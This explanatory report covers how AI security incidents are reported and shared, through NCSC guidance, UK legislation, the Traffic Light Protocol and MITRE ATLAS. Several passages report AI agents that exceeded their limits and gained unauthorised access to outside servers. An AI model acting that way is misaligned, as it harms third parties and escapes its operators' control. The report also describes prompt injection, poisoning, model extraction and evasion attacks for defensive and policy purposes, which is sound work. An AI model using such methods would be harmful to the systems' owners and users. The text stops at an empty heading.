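# Reporting AI security incidents to national cyber authorities

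## What AI security incidents are and who hears about them

An AI security incident is an event in which someone attacks or compromises an AI system, or in which an AI system compromises another system. For example, a fraudster might trick a bank's chatbot into revealing customer records, or an AI agent might get into a stranger's server while working on a task for someone else. The organisation that built or runs the system then has to decide whether to tell a government cyber agency, the people who lost data, other companies with similar systems, or the public. Much of this reporting is voluntary, but a growing number of laws require it, some with deadlines measured in hours.

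Most of the habits and rules for reporting AI security incidents come from ordinary computer security, where defenders shared warnings long before anyone attacked a language model. These habits and rules only partly apply to AI.

### Models, agents, vulnerabilities and exploits

Almost all AI in current use relies on machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data rather than following rules programmed by hand, according to *Machine learning principles*. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's technical authority on cyber security, wrote this guidance for developers. Training produces a model, which is a large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. A large language model does this with text by predicting which words are likely to come next.

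An AI agent is a model that can use tools. Software carries out the commands the model produces, returns the results to it and repeats the cycle, so an agent can read mail, run programs or log in to a server without a person approving each step.

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone do something a system's owner did not intend to allow. An exploit is the method, often a short piece of code, that uses that weakness. If a login page grants administrator rights to anyone who enters an overlong password, the faulty check is the vulnerability and the password is the exploit. In conventional software, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines and issue a patch. A weakness in a model may lie in numbers set by training rather than written by a programmer, and the NCSC warns that existing defences against attacks on machine-learning systems have significant limitations.

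*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, such as a power failure. For "incident", the guide uses the definition in a 2014 US statute, which covers an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, and also a violation, or imminent threat of violation, of law or security policy. The word "imminently" matters for reporting because it means an organisation can have an incident before it has lost anything.

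### Three kinds of incident

Some AI security incidents are attacks on an AI system's model or data. An attacker can poison a model by adding malicious data to its training set; a spam filter trained on such data might let through every message containing a chosen phrase. An attacker can also steal a model by copying its files, or by what the NCSC calls model extraction, querying the model repeatedly until the answers are enough to build a copy. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will process. For example, an assistant that summarises a mailbox may follow an instruction in one email to forward the others to an outside address.

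When someone misuses an AI system to attack others, the system may work exactly as its maker intended. For example, a criminal might use a chatbot to write phishing emails to a hospital's staff. The hospital is the victim and the chatbot's operator loses nothing, but the operator's logs may hold the best evidence of who was responsible.

In the remaining kind of incident, a model breaks into a system without anyone telling it to. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, cites recent cases involving the US AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

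These uninstructed break-ins fit poorly into the existing reporting categories. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes security reporting as assuming that a malicious attacker exploits a vulnerability and that the operator suffers the harm. Safety reporting covers harm that an AI system does to others, such as injury or property damage. An agent's break-in to another company's network belongs to both categories, because it is a safety failure for the agent's operator and a security breach for the other company.

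*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditors, similarly puts attacks on AI, conventional security weaknesses and harmful misuse in one category and unintentional failures in another. The reason given is that threat modelling and quality assurance are separate disciplines. An agent with no malicious person behind it could fit either category. The US statutory definition suits such cases better because it does not require an attacker. But all seven incidents that Nelson and colleagues give as examples are actions by "an attacker", and a company looking for a reason not to report could cite them.

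The kinds of incident also differ in how much legal risk the operator takes on by reporting. A company whose model was poisoned reports as a victim, but a company whose agent broke into someone else's server is reporting on itself, and may be giving evidence to anyone who later sues or prosecutes it. Rules that work well for victims may not work for companies that have to report on themselves.

### What a cyber authority does with a report

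A national cyber authority is the government body that receives cyber incident reports and advises on defence. The NCSC has this role in the UK, CERT-In in India, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the US.

NCSC staff first sort each report by severity. If they class an incident as significant, they assign a named lead, who works directly with the victim and schedules regular meetings. According to the NCSC's *Incident management* page, the agency can also put the victim in touch with commercial responders it has certified and advise on what to say publicly. Because the NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, it can sometimes learn things a private firm cannot, including who the attacker is, what they want and whether there are other victims.

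The NCSC may then pass anonymous technical details to other defenders to warn them. It often knows of an intrusion before the victim does, and its free Early Warning service alerts subscribers to suspicious activity on their networks. It may also notify partners abroad if an incident crosses borders. In the US, CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) describes a similar process, from triage through analysis and enrichment (adding context to the raw report) to publication.

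The slowest benefit of reporting is a national picture of attacks. Many reports together show which attackers are active and which weaknesses they favour, and the agency can update its guidance to match. This and the warnings may be the main benefits for most organisations that report. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* (2025), the NCSC received 1,727 tips in the year to August 2025 and gave support in 429 cases. Roughly three in four tips therefore led to no direct support. The NCSC rated 204 incidents as nationally significant, up from 89 the year before.

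The NCSC manages incidents of national importance and works to reduce harm, but it is not a regulator. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) monitors compliance with data protection law and enforces it. The two bodies publicly set out this division in 2019. The NCSC promises not to give a victim's details to regulators without first asking for consent, though it may share statistics and anonymous details with them. People cannot obtain the information it holds through freedom of information requests. As a result of this separation, the NCSC's *Where to Report a Cyber Incident* service tells users that their information will not go to the ICO and that they may need to report a breach of personal data there separately.

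The NCSC's undertaking about the police is looser. In a 2018 brochure, it said it would share a victim's information with other organisations only with permission or in highly exceptional circumstances, such as protecting national security. By 2023 it was saying that it may share details with law enforcement "where appropriate". Victims may care a good deal about this change because police forces investigate and prosecute, and it is significant for a company whose own agent did the breaking in.

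AI safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test what models can do and how well their safeguards hold. They may want to know about an incident because it is evidence about a model, but they do not run an emergency service for victims. In some countries, unlike in Britain, the cyber authority also collects the reports that the law requires.

### Authorities, affected parties, peers and the public

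Authorities are only one of four possible recipients of incident information, and each of the four needs something different from it.

Affected parties are the people and organisations that the incident has harmed or may soon harm, such as customers whose data has leaked, the owner of a server that an agent entered, or a business that built its product on a poisoned model. They need to know quickly what has happened to them and what to do, but they usually don't need a full technical account.

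Trusted peers are other defenders. Many belong to an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership body through which companies in one sector exchange warnings. Peers want indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as a network address or a file's fingerprint, that help them recognise the same attack. Speed matters here too, and Nelson and colleagues advise that organisations should often share lessons as soon as they identify them rather than wait for recovery, which now often takes weeks or months. They add that a service provider with many customers may be able to use one customer's incident to protect the others, if its contracts allow.

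The public hears about AI security incidents through company statements, the press and open databases. Volunteers and researchers maintain the AI Incident Database, the largest collection that *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes in detail. In March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents. It accepts reports of any alleged harm or near-harm involving AI, so security incidents are only part of it. Its entries rarely contain enough information for a cyber defender to act on.

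### The Traffic Light Protocol

A sender may trust the first recipient but worry about who receives the information next. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) addresses this with labels that specify how far a recipient may share information. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of response teams, maintains the standard, and the current version dates from August 2022. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels, one of which has a stricter variant. The uses in the right-hand column are examples.

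| Label | Who may receive the information | Possible use after an attack on an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients and nobody else | Describing an unfixed flaw in a live model to named investigators |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Giving another developer's security team the details of an attempted model theft |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | Warning a cloud provider, which can then alert the customers at risk |
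| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Circulating the addresses an attacker used |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Publishing general lessons once a fix is in place |

A recipient who wants to share information more widely than its label allows must get explicit permission from the source, and the source may add its own restrictions.

Who may read an AMBER or GREEN report depends on who counts as a client or a community. For a team with national responsibility, FIRST counts all its "stakeholders and constituents" as clients, so a company that sends such a team an AMBER report may reach many more readers than it expects. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) limits CISA's own clients to those with a legal agreement with the agency. When the sender of a GREEN report does not define the community, FIRST tells recipients to assume it means cyber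 defenders. This may leave out the machine-learning engineers best placed to use a warning about a model, so a sender who wants to reach them would need to say so on the label.

The restrictions can also keep warnings from people who need them. CISA explains that a company that has outsourced its security must ask the source before passing an AMBER warning to the firm that defends its network. An organisation that holds an AMBER+STRICT document may still act on it to protect outsiders, provided it does not share the document itself. The system depends on trust, because the labels are not legally binding and do not override disclosure laws.

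### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure governs the order in which people learn of a weakness, while the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) governs how information travels after somebody has shared it. The finder first privately tells the party that can fix the weakness. That party confirms the problem and prepares a fix, and the two agree on a publication date, often about 90 days away. If that party never answers, the finder may ask a cyber authority to act as go-between, or publish anyway once the deadline passes. The delay gives users a chance to be protected before attackers read the details, and the deadline keeps the party responsible for the fix from putting it off.

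The scheme depends on somebody being able to fix the flaw, and with AI that is not always possible. Many services run on variants of a model that anyone can download. The NCSC points out that an attacker who knows the parent model can develop an attack on it, then use that attack against a service built from it. The model's developer can release a better version but cannot recall the copies. There may be hundreds of operators to tell, with no list of who they are, and telling them all comes close to making the flaw public.

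### Detail that helps both sides

The detail that lets a defender recognise a weakness can also let an attacker exploit it. Every choice about who receives a report, how it is labelled and when it is released is a response to this problem. In its principles, the NCSC says that responsible disclosure after an attack is good practice and likely to improve security across the industry. It also warns that attackers often begin with reconnaissance, and that publishing too much detail about a model's design, performance or training data can help them. The agency asks developers to strike a balance but leaves them to decide how.

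AI is changing the trade-off between publishing details of a vulnerability and withholding them. In November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities on a scale that was once unimaginable. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, and that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. These developments can support either policy. Publishing even a vague description of a flaw is riskier than it was if a model can turn that description into a working exploit. But if attackers can find the flaw without the description, withholding it protects less and mainly leaves other defenders uninformed.

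Some incident details are safer to share than others. An attacker's network address helps defenders block an intrusion and is of little use to other attackers, but a step-by-step account of how the intruder got in can serve as instructions. For ordinary incidents, sharing the traces of an attack while withholding the method gives defenders much of what they need. Prompt injection makes this harder because the trace is often the malicious text itself, which anyone who receives it can reuse as an exploit.

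## The UK guidance on reporting to the NCSC and sharing lessons

The first version of the UK guidance, the NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), had no principle on reporting incidents. Its section on running systems dealt only with continual learning, in which a model keeps training on data it collects in use. The NCSC added a principle on incidents (4.3) in its May 2024 update. The principles are voluntary and apply to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a system with a machine-learning component, including both the company that trains a model to read scans and the hospital that buys it.

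### Principle 4.3

Under principle 4.3, an operator should have a process for securely telling the appropriate authorities about an incident. The NCSC does not define "securely". An operator would presumably want a reporting channel that does not depend on the systems under attack, because an intruder who controls a company's email can read a report sent through it.

Outsiders also need a way to report flaws to the operator. If a customer notices that a shop's chatbot reveals other customers' addresses, a published contact lets them report the problem to the shop instead of posting about it on social media. The shop can then fix the flaw with less damage to its reputation. The NCSC offers a Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit for setting up such a process.

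Operators should also give security researchers consent to report and publish vulnerabilities, because researchers who fear a lawsuit may otherwise keep quiet. Consent to publish doesn't include consent to test. Unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in the UK under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, even if the motive is good, so a researcher who wants to probe a live model still needs to know which tests the operator allows. Principle 4.3 also sets no time limit for fixing a flaw before publication, so the operator and the researcher have to agree on one.

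After an incident, operators should follow the NCSC's general advice on managing it and, "if appropriate", report it to the NCSC. Where possible, they should also share details with other machine-learning developers, whether through conferences, blogs and journals or by contributing a case study to MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. The NCSC thinks operators can probably remove the most sensitive details and still share something useful. For example, a bank that found poisoned data in its fraud detector could disclose that the bad records came from a purchased dataset and explain how its staff noticed them, without listing the signals the detector uses.

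### Lessons at the end of a system's life

Principle 5.2 applies when an operator retires a system. The team should review its design decisions, consider how it could have improved them given what happened in use, and share information about security incidents with others. The NCSC recommends a knowledge management system so that the lessons reach everyone whose work they affect. The 2022 version already included this principle and recommended it to machine-learning practitioners, senior decision makers and security professionals.

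The retirement of an AI system is a sensible time to review its lessons, because the team has the system's whole history and can publish its weaknesses more safely once nobody runs it. A first warning should come earlier, since other operators may have been running the same flawed model for years. The flaw may also survive in a replacement built from the same parent model.

Keeping evidence can conflict with protecting data. One reason to destroy an old model is that an attacker may be able to extract training data from it. But investigators may need the model, its training data and its logs to explain an incident discovered later. The NCSC advises operators, in principle 5.1, to consider for how long they may need to explain or defend actions they took based on the system's output, and which of these records they would need to do so.

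### Closed-box and open-box attacks

Principles 1.3 and 3.1 explain why an operator might hold information back. The NCSC places an attacker's knowledge of a model on a scale. At the "closed box" end, the attacker can send queries and see the model's decisions but knows nothing else about it. At the "open box" end, the attacker knows everything about the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts) and the numbers set in training.

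Suppose an attacker wants to get a malicious file past a model that screens email attachments. If the model is a closed box, they have to alter the file, submit it, see whether it gets through and try again. This can take many queries. The NCSC advises operators to watch for unusual activity (principle 3.2) and notes that many attacks involve rapid, repeated querying. If the model is an open box, the attacker can calculate on their own computer which changes would do most to make the file look harmless, then submit only the finished version. The operator's logs might show a single ordinary-looking query.

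Attackers can also move along the scale in small steps. They benefit from knowing how a system prepares its inputs, such as the size to which it shrinks every image, and from getting detailed answers. If the screening model returns "malicious, 51 per cent" instead of just "malicious", the attacker learns that the file is close to passing. With enough answers, the attacker can build a substitute model and practise on it. Hiding the scores makes these attacks harder but does not prevent them, because some techniques need only the final decision.

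Engineers need the same details to do their jobs. A maintainer who can see a model's scores may notice a problem well before users complain. The NCSC would therefore give each class of user only the detail it needs. An ordinary user might see only the decision, while an engineer servicing the system sees the scores. Someone who needs to check the system but is not fully trusted might see a graph or rounded figures, or be limited in how often they can query it.

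In principle 1.3, the NCSC recommends reviewing anything an operator plans to publish, including marketing material and privacy policies. The reviewers compare the text with known attacks and the system's own weaknesses, then consider who would benefit from publishing it and whether that is worth the risk. The NCSC leaves the decision to each operator because it depends on what the system does, who uses it and how much risk the organisation will accept. Secrecy protects some models less than others, since many came out of academic research and their details may already be public.

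This makes sense for an operator's own security. But the operator bears most of the risk of disclosure while other developers get most of the benefit, so a company that considers only its own interests will share too little. The NCSC lists benefits to the wider community among the things to weigh, but nobody checks whether operators weigh them. The case for secrecy is also much weaker for a confidential report to the NCSC than for a blog post. An operator could reasonably cite principle 1.3 to justify publishing very little, but it is a weak reason for not telling the NCSC.

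### What "if appropriate" leaves undecided

Principle 4.3 does not specify which incidents an operator should report to the NCSC, how soon, or in what detail. It also does not specify who should report when one company built the model and another runs it. Suppose a retailer discovers that hidden text on a web page made its shopping assistant reveal a discount code. The loss is trivial, but the same text might work on every assistant built on that model. The retailer may decide the incident is too small to report, and the model's developer may never hear about it.

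The principles fit AI agents even less well. The NCSC wrote them mainly about adversaries who attack a model, and they do not specifically cover reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error training method that developers now use heavily to build agents. The agency issued separate guidance on agents in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned actions. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the new guidance covers autonomy, sandboxing, monitoring and human oversight.

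The NCSC receives some reports that no law requires, and a victim whose systems are down has a good reason to ask for its help. But nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, so the number of reports it receives is weak evidence that voluntary reporting works.

The incentive to report is weakest for an operator that has already fixed the problem, or whose own agent caused it. Such an operator has little help to gain, and principle 4.3 contains no safe harbour (a rule limiting the legal consequences for organisations that report in good faith). The legal risk may also grow, which would give companies more reason to keep quiet about flaws they might have to pay for. Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that the government promised in its October 2026 budget to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for breaches.

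The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Under the code, developers and system operators publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and write, test and maintain incident management and recovery plans. The code also recommends that they support affected users during and after an incident. Operators keep logs that investigators can use. These preparations are useful, but an operator could make all of them without reporting an incident to the NCSC.

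### Legal duties now in force

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a House of Lords written answer on AI and cyber security law, Lloyd (2026) said for the government that a range of existing rules already apply to AI systems, including data protection law. Data protection law has a reporting deadline, as do the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which cover essential services such as energy, transport, health and drinking water. Whether an AI security incident triggers either duty depends on who had the incident and what harm it did. The table compares these duties with those in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would amend the 2018 regulations.

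| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection law (in force) | Organisations that control personal data | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | ICO | 72 hours |
| NIS Regulations 2018 (in force) | Operators of essential services; larger online marketplaces, search engines and cloud providers | A significant effect on the continuity of an essential service, or a substantial effect on a digital service | The sector's regulator, or the ICO for digital services | 72 hours |
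| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (not yet law) | The same organisations, plus others such as data centres and managed service providers | Significant incidents, including some that have not disrupted a service | The regulator and the NCSC | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 hours for a fuller report |

Under the 2018 regulations, the regulator passes each report on to GCHQ, the NCSC's parent body, which acts as the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). The NCSC therefore already sees some compulsory reports, but does not receive them directly from the organisations that make them.

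The 2018 test suits outages better than corrupted models. Ransomware that shuts down a hospital's booking system obviously disrupts continuity. But if someone poisons a model that ranks patients by urgency, the hospital may stay open while the model puts people in the wrong order, and managers could argue that the service continued. The regulations also count only events that have an actual adverse effect, which excludes near misses that caused no incident but foreseeably could have. They do not cover companies that only train AI models, so they would not oblige such a company to tell anyone if its agent broke into a stranger's server.

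### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government introduced the Bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, and in early December 2026 it is still not law. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the Commons considered amendments from the Lords on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the Bill again on 7 December. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a website for compliance staff, expects the main duties to take effect around 2028, once ministers have consulted and made the detailed regulations.

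The Bill would extend the 2018 regulations to data centres above a certain size, companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and large and medium managed service providers, which run IT or security for other organisations. Managed service providers are attractive targets because they have deep access to customers' systems, a minister told the Lords in a speech carried by Westminster Brief. The authorities could also designate critical suppliers to regulated organisations, which would bring them into scope. Most businesses would remain outside it. In the Commons committee, a minister defended a narrow focus on "keeping the lights on, the taps running and the NHS going", according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting)*.

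The first notice, due within 24 hours, would need only basic information about the organisation, the service and the incident. The test for reporting would also be broader. Comms Council UK (2026), a telecoms trade body, notes that the new definition of an incident includes events capable of affecting a system, even if no data is compromised. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reports that the government widened the test again in September 2026. A poisoned model that has not yet caused disruption is more likely to be reportable under these rules than under the present ones.

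The 24-hour reporting period starts when an organisation becomes aware of the incident. This timing could be a problem for AI incidents. The NCSC warns in its principles that operators cannot rely on a model to detect a rise in its own error rate. An organisation that monitors its models badly may therefore discover an incident late and still report it on time.

The NCSC would receive these notices at the same time as the regulator. Its promise not to pass organisations' details to regulators without consent would therefore matter less to regulated organisations, because the regulator would already know. Digital service providers, managed service providers and data centre operators would also have to notify any customers the incident had probably harmed. These messages can look like fraud because they often ask people to change a password. In a survey for Exclaimer, which sells email software,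 46% of 1,000 UK adults had questioned whether a message they received was genuine.

The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that regulators could also inform authorities in another country where an incident is likely to have a significant impact, and tell the public if that would help to manage the incident or prevent another. The government has since moved to limit sharing abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence partners, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Under that limit, a UK regulator could warn Germany or Australia about an incident, but not India or Japan.

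AI-specific rules came late in the Bill's passage. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the government was considering how organisations could identify and report near misses, and how to share lessons from AI incidents (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The government was also working with the NCSC and the AI Security Institute on plans for responding when agents cause serious harm. A week later it tabled an amendment on AI cyber security incidents. According to Telecompaper, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how such incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

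Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for refusal. Smith argues that a developer could come into scope as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model. Smith also complains that Parliament had almost no time to examine the clause, and that regulation may delay British access to foreign models. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US.

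The complaint about scrutiny is fair, because so much would depend on regulations that nobody has written yet. The figure on delays is less persuasive, since it describes access before the clause existed and does not isolate the effect of reporting rules. If Smith is right about critical suppliers, the clause could cover the developers that the 2018 regulations leave out, but the later regulations would still have to set the threshold and deadline for reporting an agent's break-in.

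## MITRE ATLAS case studies and anonymised incident sharing

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, offers two ways to share lessons from an AI security incident. An organisation can publish a case study in ATLAS, as the NCSC suggests, or submit the incident confidentially to the AI Incident Sharing scheme. Anyone, including attackers, can read a case study. MITRE removes identifying details from a confidential submission before passing it to a limited group of other organisations. Both routes are voluntary, and neither replaces a report to a national cyber authority.

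### How ATLAS describes an attack

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. Both call an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack a "tactic" and a method of reaching that goal a "technique". For example, stealing passwords is a tactic, and reading them from an unprotected file is a technique.

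The May 2026 release of ATLAS has 16 tactics and about 101 techniques, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, CyberDefenders' guide for security analysts. Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK, because an intruder moving through a company's network towards a model behaves much like any other intruder. The two additions are gaining access to the model and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a substitute model to practise on.

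Some techniques in the catalogue have never been used in a real attack. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three labels for the strength of the evidence behind each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic test, often by a red team (people an organisation asks to attack its own systems), and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

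A case study applies this vocabulary to a single event. It has a summary, a target, an actor (whoever carried out the attack, possibly a research team) and an ordered list of steps, each with a short description and a matching tactic and technique. MITRE's *ATLAS Data* explains that the ATLAS website checks whether an uploaded case study follows the required format. This automatic check can catch a missing field, but it can't verify that the statements are true.

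### ShadowRay as a case study

Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work, such as training a model, across a cluster of machines. Its job interface has no login and runs any code it receives, and the default settings may leave it open to the internet. Between September 2023 and March 2024, attackers used exposed clusters to steal data and computing power from organisations in education, cryptocurrency, biopharma and other sectors, according to *ShadowRay* (2024), MITRE's ATT&CK entry on the campaign. Researchers at the security company Oligo discovered the campaign.

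PromptRiskDB's *ShadowRay* reproduces the seven steps of the ATLAS case study. Many of the descriptions mix what Oligo found with what an attacker could do, so the table separates the two.

| Step | Tactic | What an attacker could do | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Search the internet for exposed clusters | Nothing stated |
| 2 | Initial access | Run code through the job interface | Attackers had exploited clusters for at least seven months |
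| 3 | Collection | Copy models and data | Several organisations' live AI work on exposed clusters |
| 4 | Credential access | Take keys stored on the cluster | Keys for cloud, payment and AI services |
| 5 | Exfiltration | Send stolen material out | Signs of connections that let outsiders keep running commands |
| 6 | Initial access | Use a stolen key to replace the victim's models with malicious ones | Nothing stated |
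| 7 | Impact | Drain accounts and run up computing bills | Software mining cryptocurrency |

A developer who uses Ray can act on this immediately by taking the cluster off the public internet, replacing any keys stored on it and looking for mining software. Other developers can also learn from it, because the attackers got in through the software around the models and did not have to trick or poison a model.

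*Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why the problem lasted. People disagreed about whether the missing login was a vulnerability or a feature, so security scans did not look for it. A company could have scanned its cluster, received a clean result and still had a cluster open to anyone. In December 2024 the flaw was still unpatched, and Ray's maker maintained that nobody should run the software outside a strictly controlled network.

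The case study does not name any victims, identify the attackers or include indicators of compromise. It also does not describe how any victim noticed the intrusion, what the victim did next or whether that worked.

Step 6 is the most worrying for other AI developers, because a malicious model could spread to everyone who downloads it. But the case study says only that this was possible. A company that had downloaded one of the victims' models could not tell from the case study whether to be concerned.

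These gaps are understandable in an account based on an outside firm's research. The victims know how they discovered the problem, but few companies want to publish that under their own name.

### The AI Incident Sharing initiative

MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing on 2 October 2024 through its Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research body funded by companies. Anyone can submit an incident through a public website, and MITRE (2024) says the scheme covers accidents as well as attacks. A company whose AI agent broke into someone else's server could therefore use it, even though ATLAS is about adversaries.

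Colter and colleagues list four kinds of information worth sharing: the AI artefacts affected (such as models and datasets), the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. For the bank that found poisoned data from a purchased dataset in its fraud detector, the artefacts are the detector and the dataset, the system is the payment service, and the users are the bank's customers. The bank may know nothing about the attacker. It could explain that it detected the incident after an analyst noticed a rise in complaints about one type of payment, which might be the most useful information for another bank.

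Christina Liaghati, MITRE's AI security lead, told IT Brew that MITRE kept the number of required fields low to make the form easy to complete (*MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, 2024). This probably brings in more reports, but it also allows reports with very little detail.

Submissions use a format based on STIX 2.1 (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard for describing cyber threats in a form that software can read. STIX breaks an incident into objects, such as an attacker, a method, a victim or a network address, and records the relationships between them. In the bank's case, one object might describe data poisoning and another the bank, with a link recording that the data poisoning targeted the bank. A file containing a set of these objects is called a bundle.

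A shared format lets a computer search hundreds of incidents for the same method, which is hard to do when each company writes its own narrative. Many security teams already have tools that read STIX, so they don't need new ones for AI. STIX also lets a sender attach TLP labels to individual parts of a record, so in principle the bank could restrict its name to MITRE and share the description of the poisoning more widely.

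According to Liaghati and Baker (2024), organisations share incidents with MITRE under a data-sharing agreement, and MITRE stores them in a protected database. It can then anonymise the data for a "trusted community" of recipients and combine incidents into charts of trends, though the charts were only a concept at the launch. MITRE cites two of its existing programmes as models: the public CVE list of software vulnerabilities, which it runs for CISA, and a database that the aviation industry uses to share safety data.

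Submitting an incident is also how an organisation gets MITRE to consider it for the trusted community, whose members can see one another's anonymised data. This gives companies a selfish reason to contribute, which the NCSC's principles do not. But a small company that has had no incident, or has not noticed one, may miss warnings that would help it. Liaghati and Baker also invited organisations to submit successful red-team exercises, so a company might qualify by describing a test on its own system instead of admitting to an embarrassing incident.

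### Who the partners are

Sixteen organisations worked with MITRE on Secure AI, the project that produced the scheme.

| Sector | Founding partners |
|---|---|
| Security | AttackIQ, BlueRock, Cato Networks, CrowdStrike, HiddenLayer |
| Finance | Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Standard Chartered, FS-ISAC (the sector's sharing centre) |
| Technology | Fujitsu, Intel, Microsoft |
| Communications | Verizon Business |
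| Healthcare | HCA Healthcare |
| Consulting | Booz Allen Hamilton |
| Industry association | Cloud Security Alliance |

Most of these organisations use AI or sell security for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on either this list or the list of contributors MITRE published in May 2026. The later list includes more companies from outside the US, such as Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank and Siemens.

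Frontier developers have a separate channel through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-supported non-profit. FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that this channel covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and that the forum takes no part in mandatory reporting. The US government has proposed an AI information-sharing centre, and an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance plans a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026). Companies may soon have to choose among several channels for sharing an incident, and patterns are harder to spot if each channel receives only some of the cases.

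### Results since 2024

*Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) set out four aims for the 2025 programme: to expand ATLAS, speed up incident sharing, make reports of AI vulnerabilities reproducible, and develop ways to rehearse attacks. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reported that the project had helped to add more than 20 case studies and more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, with better coverage of agents. MITRE had also produced its first rapid-response report on an emerging incident, and it now updates ATLAS every month, whereas in 2024 it released major updates twice a year.

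The public ATLAS catalogue is growing faster. It opened in June 2021 with 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021), and had 33 in September 2025 and 57 in May 2026. MITRE added 24 in those last eight months, compared with 20 in the previous four years.

The confidential scheme is much harder to judge. Cunningham and Dotter count techniques, mitigations and case studies, but they don't say how many incidents organisations have submitted or how many members the trusted community has. MITRE may find the numbers embarrassingly low, or may not think them worth publishing. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the exchange works, and MITRE could publish a yearly total without identifying anyone.

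The 57 case studies do not fill this gap, because they include red-team exercises. CyberDefenders describes all 57 as real attacks, but its own guide opens with an exercise in which Microsoft's red team attacked one of the company's internal models. Another case study, "Microsoft Azure Service Disruption", is also a red-team exercise despite its title, as the steps reproduced by PromptRiskDB show.

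MITRE distinguishes incidents from exercises, but this doesn't show how many accounts come from victims, and MITRE publishes no such breakdown. ShadowRay, for example, counts as an incident, but the evidence came from Oligo, a security company. Security companies also have a commercial reason to contribute. In 2025, Trend Micro promoted its own case study as "both rare and highly impactful" in a post that also advertised its security platform.

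Some ATLAS case studies describe well-documented crimes. In one, two people in China used a modified phone and crude videos made from black-market photographs to fool a facial recognition system. They then issued fake invoices through a tax system and stole $77 million. MITRE (2023) says somebody submitted this case to ATLAS but does not name the submitter.

The reliance on documented attacks also makes ATLAS less useful for preparing for new ones. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for this and for gaps in its coverage of multi-agent systems. MITRE has since added material on agents. But a catalogue of past attacks will always lag behind attackers, and the lag is longer if victims don't share their incidents.

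### Anonymity when there are few developers

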